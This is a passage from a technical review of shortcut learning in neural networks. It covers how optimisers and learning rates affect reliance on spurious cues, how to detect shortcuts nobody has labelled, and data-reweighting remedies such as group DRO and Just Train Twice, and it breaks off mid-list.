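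Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, argue that Adam is less prone to simplicity bias than gradient descent. They analyse a task in which one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses both coordinates. They prove that every neuron trained by gradient descent ends up using only the horizontal coordinate, while sign-based training, a simplified form of Adam, produces neurons that use both. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss. In experiments with ordinary Adam and finite data, Adam's accuracy was 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher.

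They then compared SGD and Adam on six benchmarks with spurious correlations. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious cue is negation words. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the cue is mentions of demographic groups. Dominoes joins a picture of a car or truck to a picture of a 0 or 1. The Boolean data are staircase functions that follow Qiu and colleagues' design.

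| Dataset | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | worst-group accuracy | 72.0 ± 0.9% | 73.4 ± 2.6% |
| CelebA | worst-group accuracy | 67.6 ± 3.1% | 68.2 ± 2.7% |
| MultiNLI | worst-group accuracy | 54.4 ± 1.6% | 67.2 ± 1.9% |
| CivilComments | worst-group accuracy | 43.7 ± 4.2% | 69.6 ± 2.2% |
| Dominoes, p = 0.95 | decoded worst-group accuracy | 71.0 ± 0.6% | 84.7 ± 0.2% |
| Boolean, p = 0.9 | decoded core correlation | 0.51 ± 0.08 | 0.87 ± 0.03 |

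Adam had the higher average on all six datasets, but the differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are smaller than the variation between runs. For these two datasets, Vasudeva and colleagues tried four combinations of learning rate and weight penalty for Adam but took a single setting for SGD from earlier work. On CivilComments, SGD was ten points worse even on the average over all groups, so it may have trained the language model poorly overall.

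Adam's lead over SGD on Dominoes is large, but some of it could come from a poor choice of learning rate for SGD. SGD started at 0.001, the lowest rate in Barsbey and colleagues' ResNet-18 sweep on the similar MNIST-CIFAR images, although the Dominoes batches were smaller. Adam also improved what the network represented much more than what it used to make predictions. Without refitting the last layer, worst-group accuracy was only 14.2% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD. At p = 0.99, it was close to zero with both, although decoded accuracy was still 11 points higher with Adam.

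The Boolean data provide the best evidence, since the researchers tuned the learning rate for both optimisers. The network learned the cue early with either optimiser. With Adam, it soon lost much of the cue and learned the core feature, while with SGD it kept the cue and learned only part of the core feature. The size of Adam's advantage depended on the starting weights. The table shows results for the starting weights that gave the largest gap. With three other sets, the decoded core correlation was between 0.75 and 0.79 for SGD and between 0.84 and 0.89 for Adam.

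Small batches can also weaken Adam's effect. In the cluster task, Adam's boundary was closer to a straight line with batches of 50 than with the full dataset. Batch noise probably makes the sign of a small gradient less reliable, so the weaker feature loses some of the advantage Adam gives it. Advice about batch size from SGD experiments may therefore not apply to Adam.

### Muon and the faint pixel

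Muon, a newer optimiser popular for training language models, treats features even more equally than Adam does. The update to a layer is a matrix that can be split into separate directions, each with its own strength. Muon makes these strengths roughly equal before it changes the weights.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon in a two-layer linear network. Gradient descent from small starting weights learns one direction at a time, and a direction with strength s in the data takes a time proportional to 1/s. The simplified Muon learns all directions at the same rate, and each takes a time proportional to √s. If one feature is four times as strong as another, gradient descent learns it four times as fast, while the simplified Muon learns the weaker feature in half the time it needs for the stronger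 one.

Dragutinović and colleagues studied how this affects shortcuts by adding a single bright pixel to every MNIST training image, in a position that identified the digit. No training image contradicted the pixel, so p = 1. They trained a small convolutional network with batches of 64 and picked the best learning rate for each optimiser. In one test they removed the pixel, and in another they moved it to the position for a different digit.

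With the pixel at its standard brightness, SGD did better than Muon and Adam. The SGD network relied on digit shape alone for longer and reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel. When the pixel and the digit indicated different classes, the trained SGD network more often predicted the digit's class, while the Muon network more often predicted the pixel's. This difference remained after 100 epochs. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon began to do better than SGD.

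Throughout training, a linear classifier could decode both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks represented both features, but the choice of optimiser affected how strongly they used each one. In further runs, only 90% or 95% of the training images had a pixel, but it always indicated the correct class, so no examples conflicted with the cue. SGD again did better with faint pixels but not with bright ones.

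The comparison uses each network's peak accuracy on the shifted test, but someone without such a test would not know when to stop training to reach that peak. The networks were also tiny. Dragutinović and colleagues found another advantage for SGD in a small transformer trained on number sequences, where only the model trained with SGD could apply its rule to a step size it had not seen. That advantage disappeared when they switched to cross-entropy loss or added standard transformer components, so there is little reason to expect these results to hold unchanged in large language models.

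### When each optimiser helps

Adam's success on Dominoes and SGD's success with the faint pixel are compatible, because the cue was easier than the core feature in one case and harder in the other. A simple linear model makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose the core input is ±1, the cue input is ±A, and all weights start at zero. At the start of training, the cue's contribution to the score grows faster than the core feature's by a factor of

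- A² × (2p − 1) with gradient descent
- A with sign-based updates, for any p above 0.5

At p = 0.95, a cue three times as large as the core feature grows 8.1 times as fast as that feature under gradient descent, but only 3 times as fast under sign-based updates. Sign-based updates treat the two equally, which helps the core feature here. If the cue is only half as large as the core feature, it grows 0.23 times as fast under gradient descent and 0.5 times as fast under sign-based updates, so sign-based updates give the cue a bigger role than gradient descent does.

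The second factor also no longer depends on the aligned share. With A = 1, gradient descent learns a cue at p = 0.6 only a fifth as fast as the core feature, while sign-based updates learn both at the same speed. That equal speed assumes that the sign of the average gradient is known exactly. With real batches, the gradient for a weakly correlated cue often has the wrong sign, which slows learning of the cue again. Still, a sign-based optimiser could learn weak correlations that SGD would leave mostly unlearned.

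A typical shortcut, such as colour or background, is the stronger feature, so Adam or Muon is a reasonable first choice. But the learning rate can matter more than the optimiser. With PSGD, another optimiser that rescales its updates, Barsbey and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored from 24.2% to 93.1% on Colored-MNIST depending on the learning rate. Comparing two optimisers at one learning rate each therefore provides very little information.

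### A tuning procedure

Someone with a known cue and at least some conflicting examples could tune these settings as follows.

1. **Set aside balanced validation data.** Use accuracy on conflicting examples, or worst-group accuracy, to choose between settings.
2. **Find the upper limit of the learning rate.** Start low and multiply the rate by about three each time, until training diverges or balanced accuracy collapses. The limit varies too much to copy from elsewhere. Barsbey and colleagues' sweeps ended at 0.5 for a fully connected network on Colored-MNIST and at 0.0001 for the pretrained transformer.
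3. **Train every run to the same training accuracy, with at least three seeds.** With a fixed number of epochs, a low rate may look worse only because the run is unfinished. Choose the best rate at which all the seeds succeed.
4. **Repeat the sweep after changing the batch size, momentum or optimiser.** Each of these changes the size of the steps, so the old best rate may no longer be the best. Compare optimisers only at their own best rates.
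5. **Add an L2 penalty last.** At a high learning rate, it raised the best ResNet-18 result on Colored-MNIST from 92.2% to 94.3%.
6. **If the final model needs a low learning rate, lower it late.** The first thousand or so steps seem to be the ones that need the high rate.

Measuring the delay requires using the same learning rate, batch size and optimiser in the runs with and without the correlation. Otherwise, the effect of a higher learning rate will look like the effect of a weaker shortcut.

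Training curves usually show whether a setting is too high or too low. The learning rate is probably too low, or the batch too large, if training accuracy reaches 100% while accuracy on held-out conflicting examples has levelled off far below it. The rate is probably too high if the loss spikes without recovering, if results vary widely between seeds, or if accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples falls together. If decoded accuracy is high but the network's own accuracy on conflicting examples is low, refitting the last layer could fix the problem directly and would probably take less compute than more tuning. If reliance on the cue increases with the learning rate, the training set may contain no conflicting examples, which is worth checking.

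## Finding a shortcut that nobody labelled

The measurements and tuning steps so far depend on knowing which examples conflict with the cue. If nobody has labelled a cue, a developer has to find candidates and then test whether the model uses them. The training data alone can't show which candidates are spurious. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature will keep predicting the label elsewhere. The developer therefore needs outside knowledge, for instance that a hospital tag on an X-ray has nothing to do with arthritis.

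The cheapest place to look for candidates is the training run itself, which costs little more than saving some checkpoints.

### Errors early in training

A network that learns the cue before the intended task will, for a time, classify aligned examples correctly and conflicting ones incorrectly. Just Train Twice, a widely used method for data without cue labels, stops a first model during this period, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model with more weight on those examples. SPARE, a related method, clusters the training examples early in training instead of collecting errors.

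Qiu and colleagues measured how well these methods recover the conflicting examples. If A is the set that a method collects and B is the set of examples that really conflict, then

Jaccard score = (number of examples in both A and B) / (number in at least one of them)

A score of 1 means a perfect match. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 training images conflict with the cue (p = 0.95), and that an early model gets 400 of them wrong, along with 100 of the 9,500 aligned images. The set of conflicting images and the set of errors share 400 images and cover 600 in total, so the score is 400/600, or 0.67. If the model instead gets 950 aligned images wrong, the total grows to 1,450 and the score drops to 0.28.

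As p rises, conflicting examples become rarer, so ordinary mistakes make them harder to find. At p = 0.99, the error rates that gave 0.67 would give only 0.39.

Both methods recovered the conflicting examples well when the cue was much simpler than the core feature, as in the parity data. They did badly on the difficult staircase task and on the images that combine a cat or dog with a vehicle. Even when Qiu and colleagues repeated the search after every epoch, the best score stayed below 0.5. On these tasks the network learns both features at once, so conflicting examples never make up most of its errors. Retraining with the best set found did not improve worst-group accuracy. Both methods also scored poorly on all the real datasets tested.

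Even a good result is hard to use, because calculating the Jaccard score and picking the best epoch requires cue labels. Ranking examples by their loss has a similar problem. Conflicting examples tend to come near the top, but nobody knows how many to take. If 500 examples conflict and 1,000 are taken, the score can't exceed 0.5, even if all 500 are among them.

Early errors can also be unrelated to the cue. The network that Lim and colleagues trained on shrunken birds at first classified every image as a landbird, so its early errors would have been the waterbirds, whatever their background. And at p = 1, there are no conflicting examples to collect.

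Murali and colleagues measure how early in the network, as well as how early in training, the model reaches its final answer. Their measure is *prediction depth*, the layer from which a simple classifier reading the network's internal representation already gives that answer. A patch of colour might be enough to determine the answer in the first few layers, while recognising an object takes more. If many examples have a low prediction depth early in training, the feature responsible is a potential shortcut. It may instead be the core feature, if that is the easy one, as it was when Nam and colleagues made colour the target. A spurious cue as complex as the core feature would not produce low prediction depths, so this method would miss it.

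### Patterns in held-out errors

A model that has memorised its training set still makes errors on held-out images. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for what these errors have in common. For each class, they train a linear classifier to predict whether the model will get an image right. The classifier takes as input the image's representation from CLIP, a pretrained network that represents images and captions in the same space. The model's own representation worked less well, probably because the model had memorised the few training images that conflicted with the shortcut and represented them differently from similar new images.

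In one test, a model had to tell old faces from young ones in a version of CelebA where most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged. The method identified these groups more reliably than the confidence scores of an early-stopped model did. Because CLIP also represents text, the method can select a caption that describes the errors, so a person doesn't have to guess what the misclassified faces have in common.

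The validation set in this test was balanced by age and gender, but few people looking for an unknown cue will have a balanced set. Errors can also form a clear pattern without a shortcut. The researchers removed most of the beavers from a class of aquatic mammals, and most of one type from each of 19 other classes. The top caption then named the scarce type in 80% of the classes. Those models needed more examples of that type, and there was no misleading cue to remove.

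### Heatmaps and interpretable units

Another approach is to trace a prediction back to the parts of the input that produced it. *Feature attribution* methods give every pixel a score for its effect on the output and display the scores as a heatmap. A heatmap can show that a model is using a tag in the corner of an X-ray. It is much less useful for a cue such as overall brightness, which has no particular location, and it covers only one image at a time.

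The spuriosity rankings of Wang and colleagues summarise whole classes. The method uses a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs, because units in such a network tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each ImageNet class, Wang and colleagues selected the five units in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the class score. People then looked at the five images that activated each unit most, with heatmaps and versions of the images altered to exaggerate the pattern, and marked the unit as core or spurious for that class. One unit responded to flowers, which are core for daisies and spurious for monarch butterflies. People marked 630 of the 5,000 class-unit pairs as spurious.

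An image's spuriosity is its average activation on the spurious units, with each unit standardised within the class. Sorting images by spuriosity puts those without the usual cue at one end, so a developer gets a set of probable conflicting examples as well as a description of the cue.

A new dataset requires only fitting a new output layer to the pretrained units, which takes minutes. Wang and colleagues did this for hair colour in CelebA, where gender is the well-known cue, and found units suggesting that skin colour was another. In a face dataset not built to study shortcuts, they found that a suit and tie was a cue for men and the colour pink was a cue for women.

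The units belong to a different network from the one under investigation. This matters less than it might because the gaps between images with strong and weak cues were highly correlated across the 89 models compared. But the method will still miss any cue that none of the selected units detects. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) avoids using a second network by tracing connections between concepts inside a vision transformer. Without any human labelling, it links "freight car" to graffiti and "hummingbird" to bird feeders, which are both cues that earlier work had found.

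### Ranking thousands of concepts

Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, start from a long list of words, so that nobody has to guess the cue in advance. The models they study take images and text and answer in text. Their method works as follows:

1. A network similar to CLIP scores how well each of about 20,000 common English words, plus some medical terms, fits each image.
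2. For each word, linear regression finds the direction in the multimodal model's activations that best predicts those scores.
3. The method calculates how much the model's answer would change if its activations moved a little in that direction.
4. It repeats the process on resampled sets of images and keeps the words whose effect is reliably different from zero, with a very strict threshold because there are so many words.

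The third step uses the slope of the model's score for an answer such as "malignant":

sensitivity = average over images of (slope of the score with respect to the activations) · (direction for the word)

This step is meant to separate what the model uses from what merely accompanies its answers. To test this, the researchers audited models on images whose correlations differed from those in the training data. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo on pictures of simple shapes with two features. The first feature correlated positively with the label in both the training and the audit images. The second had a correlation of −0.8 with the label in training, equivalent to p = 0.9 for the opposite label, but correlated positively with the label in the audit images.

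Across 60 fine-tuned models, concept ranking gave the right direction for the second feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlates concepts with the model's outputs. In the audit images, the two features tend to appear together, so an output that follows the first feature also appears to follow the second. A hospital auditing a model on its own patients faces much the same problem, because it rarely has the model's training data.

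Concept ranking failed for position. In a test without the mismatch, sensitivity tracked the measured effect of changing a feature for six of eight feature pairs, but not for left versus right or top versus bottom. Heatmaps are good at detecting these cues. Concept ranking also needs access to the model's gradients, so it can't be used on commercial models available only through an API.

The words used to name concepts can also mislead. On photographs of skin lesions, "tattoo" and "purpura" (a purple rash) were among the concepts that most increased the predicted probability of cancer. The images that activated them most showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. On chest X-rays, "wiring" referred to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. The ink, wires and leads are all signs that a doctor already suspected or was treating an illness. *Probing the Probes*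 (2025) finds that such mismatches between name and content are common, at least for concept directions obtained by training a classifier. The classifier can recognise a concept accurately while relying heavily on something that only tends to accompany it.

### Why explanations miss unknown cues

Demonstrations of explanation methods often use a cue the researchers already know about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user doesn't know the cue. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They then compared models that clearly relied on the cue with models that did not. Adding the cue to images from other classes produced the associated class more than 85% of the time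 in the first group and less than 10% of the time in the second.

One study examined three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, concept scores, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. When an image did not contain the cue, explanations from models that relied on it and models that did not were too similar to reveal the problem reliably. A user who doesn't suspect a cue, such as a tag, has no reason to choose an image that contains it, and so may never see it highlighted. Heatmaps also produced false alarms by highlighting a cue that the model did not rely on.

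The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Only some participants were warned about possible spurious cues. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect the problem, while warned participants were helped only by concept scores, and only when the cue was visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about some explanation methods, but choosing which images to inspect remains difficult.

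Newer methods reduce this difficulty by searching many explanations for recurring patterns. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts in temporal explanations* (2026) tested such a method on five planted sounds, four of which the classifiers had learned as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four, described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reported a 79% success rate for its method on planted shortcuts. These results are encouraging, but planted cues are usually more distinct than natural ones, and five sounds are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

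### Adding and removing the cue

The most convincing way to test a suspected shortcut is to change that cue in the input. Janizek and colleagues did this with the ink marks. Their ranking had suggested that one OpenFlamingo model used ink on darker skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, but on lighter skin only without examples. They generated pictures of unmarked skin and drew purple dots on them. The dots affected the predicted probability of cancer in only the three situations suggested by the ranking. The same model could therefore pass a test for this shortcut with one prompt and fail it with another.

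Removing a cue requires more care, because the edited input may look unfamiliar to the model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* includes a good control for this. Models had to recognise whether an X-ray was a frontal view. One trained on the original images lost accuracy when the researchers removed the printed text from the test images. Models trained on images without text did well with every removal method, so the edited images still contained enough information for the task.

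Researchers can also remove parts of the input without suspecting a particular shortcut. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes a method that removes one band of spatial frequencies at a time, from broad shading to fine texture, and records how much an image classifier's performance changes. A large change shows that the classifier relies on that band, but someone still has to work out what the band contains and whether it is relevant to the task.

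For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole process, from proposing possible shortcuts to testing whether a classifier uses them. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. The method then checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often on conflicting examples, which contain the pattern but have a different label.

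Finally, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second model checks the rewrites. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it reliably lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 0.03.

On MultiNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The final test confirmed nine of them as shortcuts for BERT, a pretrained language model, but only six for RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining. The three that affected only BERT were associated with contradiction. Neither model used the tenth pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten. So a strong correlation in the training data doesn't establish that a model relies on it, and two models trained on the same data can rely on different patterns.

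In film reviews, many sentiment words were strongly associated with a positive or negative label, but none of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test counted as a shortcut. An edit that removes "brilliant" and keeps the review positive has to express the praise in other words, and a classifier that has learned sentiment will make the same prediction. The test can therefore distinguish a spurious pattern from one that expresses the core feature, provided the edits preserve the label. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits for MultiNLI, 94 preserved it.

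The method can't find cues that are hard to express as a rule, such as tone or topic. In a dataset of online comments, its patterns covered six of the eight labelled demographic groups but missed "male" and "female". Edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each pattern's effect. A model that passes every test may still rely on a cue that nobody thought to edit.

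The distinction between association and use also applies to a model's internal features. A *sparse autoencoder* splits a language model's activations into thousands of features. Researchers usually choose which ones to study by how strongly they accompany some behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that a feature with a stronger association doesn't necessarily have a larger effect when edited.

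### Cues that nobody can edit out

A patient's age affects an X-ray in too many ways for researchers to add it to the image or remove it, and it is sometimes relevant to the diagnosis. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead vary how strongly the network represents age. They add a second output that predicts age from the same internal layers used for the diagnosis. Training this output in the usual way makes those layers represent age more strongly, while reversing its gradient has the opposite effect.

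For each task, they trained 125 networks, using five random seeds for each of 25 settings of this gradient. They then froze each network and measured the average error when predicting age from its last hidden layer. They also calculated an unfairness score, which is higher when the rate of correct or false diagnoses changes more steeply with the patient's age. If unfairness consistently falls as the age error rises, the network is probably using age as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut more narrowly than usual, counting only effects of age that make the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

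The researchers' main example was pleural effusion in a public collection of chest X-rays. They also changed the correlation between age and disease by leaving out some of the patients. The last row of the table comes from a model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs.

| Task and training data | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Correlation between age error and unfairness | Shortcut detected |
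|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, ages balanced | about 0 years | 0.12 | no |
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | yes |
| Effusion, correlation strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | yes |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | no |

For effusion, the sign of shortcut learning became stronger as the correlation in the training data increased. Average performance was slightly higher with the strengthened correlation (an AUC of 0.90) than with the original data (0.88), but the model was much less fair.

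These experiments also show that a network can represent a cue without relying on it heavily. Brown and colleagues compared effusion networks from which they could predict age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data and by about 47% in those trained on the strengthened correlation, so only the latter relied heavily on age.

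The test did not detect a shortcut in the acne model, even though the training data had a large age difference and the model represented age clearly and was less likely to recognise acne in older patients. Brown and colleagues suggest that the unfairness could have other causes, such as a condition looking different in different patients. But the absence of a shortcut is less certain than the table suggests. The correlation for acne (−0.18) is close to the one that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data (−0.22), although the two fell on opposite sides of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

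In another experiment, the test showed that a model for detecting enlarged hearts used race as a shortcut. Some of the networks trained for the test were fairer than the original and diagnosed the condition just as well. The method needs labels for the suspected attribute and many training runs, so it suits a developer who already has a short list of suspected shortcuts. For medical images, *ShortKit-ML* suggests starting with the scanner, the hospital, patient demographics, and visible objects such as chest drains, side markers and rulers.

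## Changing the training data or its weights

A developer who knows the cue can change how much each training example counts. The balance of the data then depends on the *effective aligned share*:

effective p = total weight of aligned examples / total weight of all examples

In a two-class task with an effective p of 0.5, the training signals for and against using the cue cancel out at the start of training, while the core feature gets its full signal.

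### Discarding or weighting

Suppose a training set has two equal classes, with 9,500 aligned and 500 conflicting images in total, so p = 0.95, and every image has a cue label. The developer can bring the effective p to 0.5 by discarding 9,000 aligned images at random (*subsampling*), multiplying the loss on each conflicting image by 19 (*upweighting*), or drawing each conflicting image 19 times as often as each aligned one (*upsampling*).

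| | Subsampling | Upweighting | Upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images available for training | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Conflicting images in a batch of 100 | 50 ± 5 | 5 ± 2 | 50 ± 5 |
| Variance of the batch gradient, relative to subsampling | 1 | 5.3 | 1 |
| Uses of each conflicting image per 10,000 draws | 10 | 1, with weight 19 | 10 |
| Uses of each aligned image per 10,000 draws | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

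The variances hold if gradients from individual images are about equally large. Upweighting is noisier because half of the total weight falls on about five images per batch. In general, it multiplies the variance by 1/(4p(1 − p)), the inverse of the factor 4p(1 − p) by which a learned shortcut multiplies the core feature's signal. Upweighting restores that signal, but batches must be 5.3 times as large to give gradients as steady as those from balanced data.

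Discarding 90% of the images loses only about half the information, because the 500 conflicting images limit the precision whether the data is weighted or subsampled. An average over all 10,000 weighted images is about as precise as one over 1,900 balanced images, and subsampling leaves 1,000 balanced images. An epoch on the subset also takes a tenth of the time.

Upweighting also changes the step size. With weights of 1 and 19, the average weight is 1.9, so the effective learning rate nearly doubles unless the developer rescales the weights.

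### Why weighting can fail

If a large network follows the colour cue and memorises the 500 conflicting images, the gradient of their loss is close to zero, and multiplying it by 19 leaves it close to zero. Upsampling has the same weakness, because showing the network each conflicting image 19 times as often as each aligned one also only multiplies that small gradient. After subsampling, a network that follows colour would have to memorise half of its training set, so colour no longer makes the set easier to fit. However, the 1,000 images that remain may be too few for the network to learn shape.

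*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for handling shifts between data sources, cites earlier work on networks with more parameters than training examples. In that work, subsampling the majority gave low error on the minority, but upweighting the minority did not.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, saw a similar failure when they balanced classes, which requires no cue labels, instead of groups. They fine-tuned pretrained models for longer than usual and without early stopping. On CelebA, where non-blond people outnumber blond people by 5.71 to 1, both upsampling and upweighting made worst-group accuracy collapse during training until it was no better than without balancing. The same happened on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the small group within the smaller class, such as blond men,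 and well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent it.

Subsampling by class worked better on CelebA because it kept every blond man and raised their share of the data about 3.4-fold. It did harm on Waterbirds, where the larger class, landbirds, contains only 184 birds on water. Cutting that class to the size of the smaller one leaves about 56 of them, which removes more than half of the conflicting images overall and keeps the aligned share at 0.95. Class balancing is therefore a poor substitute for group balancing when the larger class contains a small conflicting group.

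LaBonte and colleagues also tried a compromise that discards part of the larger class and upsamples the smaller class to make up the rest of the difference. It beat all three standard methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it reduced the collapse but did not beat subsampling.

Equal group sizes are not always the best target either. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 with the amount of data fixed. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1. The ratio is worth tuning if there is enough validation data.

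### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Its objective is to find the network weights W that minimise the loss of the worst group:

minimise over W: the largest of the groups' average losses

The method keeps a weight q for every group, starting with equal weights, and makes two updates per step:

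1. Multiply each group's q by exp(s × the group's average loss), then rescale so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Move W downhill on the sum of q × average loss over the groups.

The constant s controls how fast the group weights change. *Peel, Don't Whack* uses 0.01.

Equal group weights give an effective p of 0.5, and group DRO lowers it further as long as the conflicting groups have the higher loss. Suppose a network trained at p = 0.95 has learned only the cue, so its loss is 0.05 on aligned examples and 3.0 on conflicting ones. If those losses stayed the same for 100 steps, the conflicting groups would have 19 times the weight of the aligned ones, which is an effective p of 0.05. In practice, the conflicting groups' loss would fall well before step 100, so the weights would shift more slowly.

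Group DRO needs cue labels for the whole training set, but it takes only one training run and adds little computation to each step. It can also fail when the model memorises the training data, because the group weights hardly matter once all the group losses are close to zero. It therefore usually needs early stopping or a strong penalty on large model weights.

### Starting balanced and adding data

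Another way to use the same labels is to balance the data only at the start. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, based this method on an analysis of early training in a small convolutional network. Each input contains a core patch of size β_c, a cue patch of size β_s and a patch of noise. The network cubes the response of each neuron, so a neuron's weight x on a feature grows roughly as

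new x = x + η × A × x²

where A is about β_c³ for the core feature and at least about β_s³(2p − 1) for the cue. The cue wins the race when

β_s³ × (2p − 1) > β_c³

This resembles Fazla and Hashemi's strength condition, but the cubes increase the cue's advantage. The cue has to be only 1.26 times as large as the core feature at p = 0.75, and 1.04 times as large at p = 0.95.

Growth in proportion to x² also turns a moderate lead into a very large one. If the cue is 1.5 times as large as the core feature and p = 0.95, the cue's A is about three times as large. If the two weights start equal, the core weight has grown by only about half by the time the cue weight becomes very large. Deng and colleagues prove that by the end of this early period the network has learned the cue and almost nothing of the core feature, so the network's accuracy is p and its worst-group accuracy is zero. The theorem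 doesn't cover later training, when the core feature may catch up.

Progressive data expansion has two stages. The warm-up stage trains the model on a random subset in which every group is cut to the size of the smallest. The expansion stage repeatedly adds a small random batch of the remaining data and trains the model further after each addition. The final model is the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

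In the example with 10,000 images, the warm-up set has 1,000 images at p = 0.5. The remaining images are all aligned, so adding them raises p to 0.75 at 2,000 images, 0.9 at 5,000 and back to 0.95 at 10,000. The network is supposed to have learned the core feature by then.

Deng and colleagues credit momentum with keeping the core feature ahead of the cue during the expansion. That can't be the whole reason, because a typical momentum of 0.9 averages over only about ten steps. Their growth rule suggests a longer-lasting effect. With the numbers above, the core feature stays ahead if its weight is more than about three times the cue's when the expansion begins. Examples that the network already classifies by shape also produce little gradient for colour.

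In 2023, they reported an average gain of 2.8 percentage points in worst-group accuracy over the best earlier method, with training up to ten times as fast. The method needs cue labels for the training set and adds several settings to tune, including the length of the warm-up and the size of each addition.

### The second stage of Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice trains a new model on the full dataset, with λ copies of each example that its first model misclassified. *Peel, Don't Whack* uses the first model's errors after one epoch and sets λ to 100, or 50 on CelebA.

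The effective p depends on how many of the first model's errors are images that conflict with the cue. The table continues the example with 9,500 aligned and 500 conflicting images. In both columns the first model gets 400 conflicting images wrong, but it gets a different number of aligned images wrong in each.

| λ | Effective p with 100 aligned errors | Effective p with 950 aligned errors |
|---|---|---|
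| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

As λ grows, the effective p approaches the share of aligned images among the errors, which is 0.20 in the left column and 0.70 in the right. If most of the errors are aligned, no value of λ can balance the data. Repetition also lengthens training. With 500 errors and λ = 50, an epoch has 34,500 images instead of 10,000.

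A set of errors can be useful even if it contains many aligned examples. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a detection method that flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as there were conflicting ones. Rebalancing with these flags still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. This fits the calculation, where a set with all 500 conflicting images and 500 aligned ones can bring the effective p close to 0.5. However, the evidence comes from one dataset and one random seed.

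*Let Samples Speak* (2025) compares published results for Just Train Twice with standard training:

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, standard | Worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice | Average accuracy, standard | Average accuracy, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 72.6% | 82.1% | 78.6% |
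| CivilComments | 57.1% | 69.3% | 92.3% | 91.1% |

*Let Samples Speak* misleadingly lists the method as needing no cue labels. The results table in *SAGE* (2026) gives the same 81.1% on CelebA for a version tuned with cue labels on the validation set, but only 40.6% without them, which is lower than standard training. The best λ also varies between datasets. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) used 50 for a set of skin images and 20 for a version of MNIST, after tuning for worst-group accuracy. The method doesn't need cue labels on the training set, but good results still seem to depend on having them on the validation set.

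### Selecting a tenth of the data

Fazla and Hashemi use no cue labels to select their training data. They score how hard the cue and the core feature are to learn in each image, choose a small subset and train an ordinary model on it. The scores are a cheap substitute for measuring how far a network has to memorise an example. The method has five steps:

1. **Train a biased model.** After each epoch, give each example a weight of exp(−loss / median loss). Examples that the model already fits count for more, which strengthens its reliance on the cue.
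2. **Train a second model to supply what the first one lacks.** Freeze the biased model and add the logarithm of its probabilities to the second model's scores before computing the loss.
3. **Score every example twice.** Average its loss over the epochs of each model. A high loss under the biased model suggests a conflicting example, and a high loss under the second model suggests a core feature that is hard to learn.
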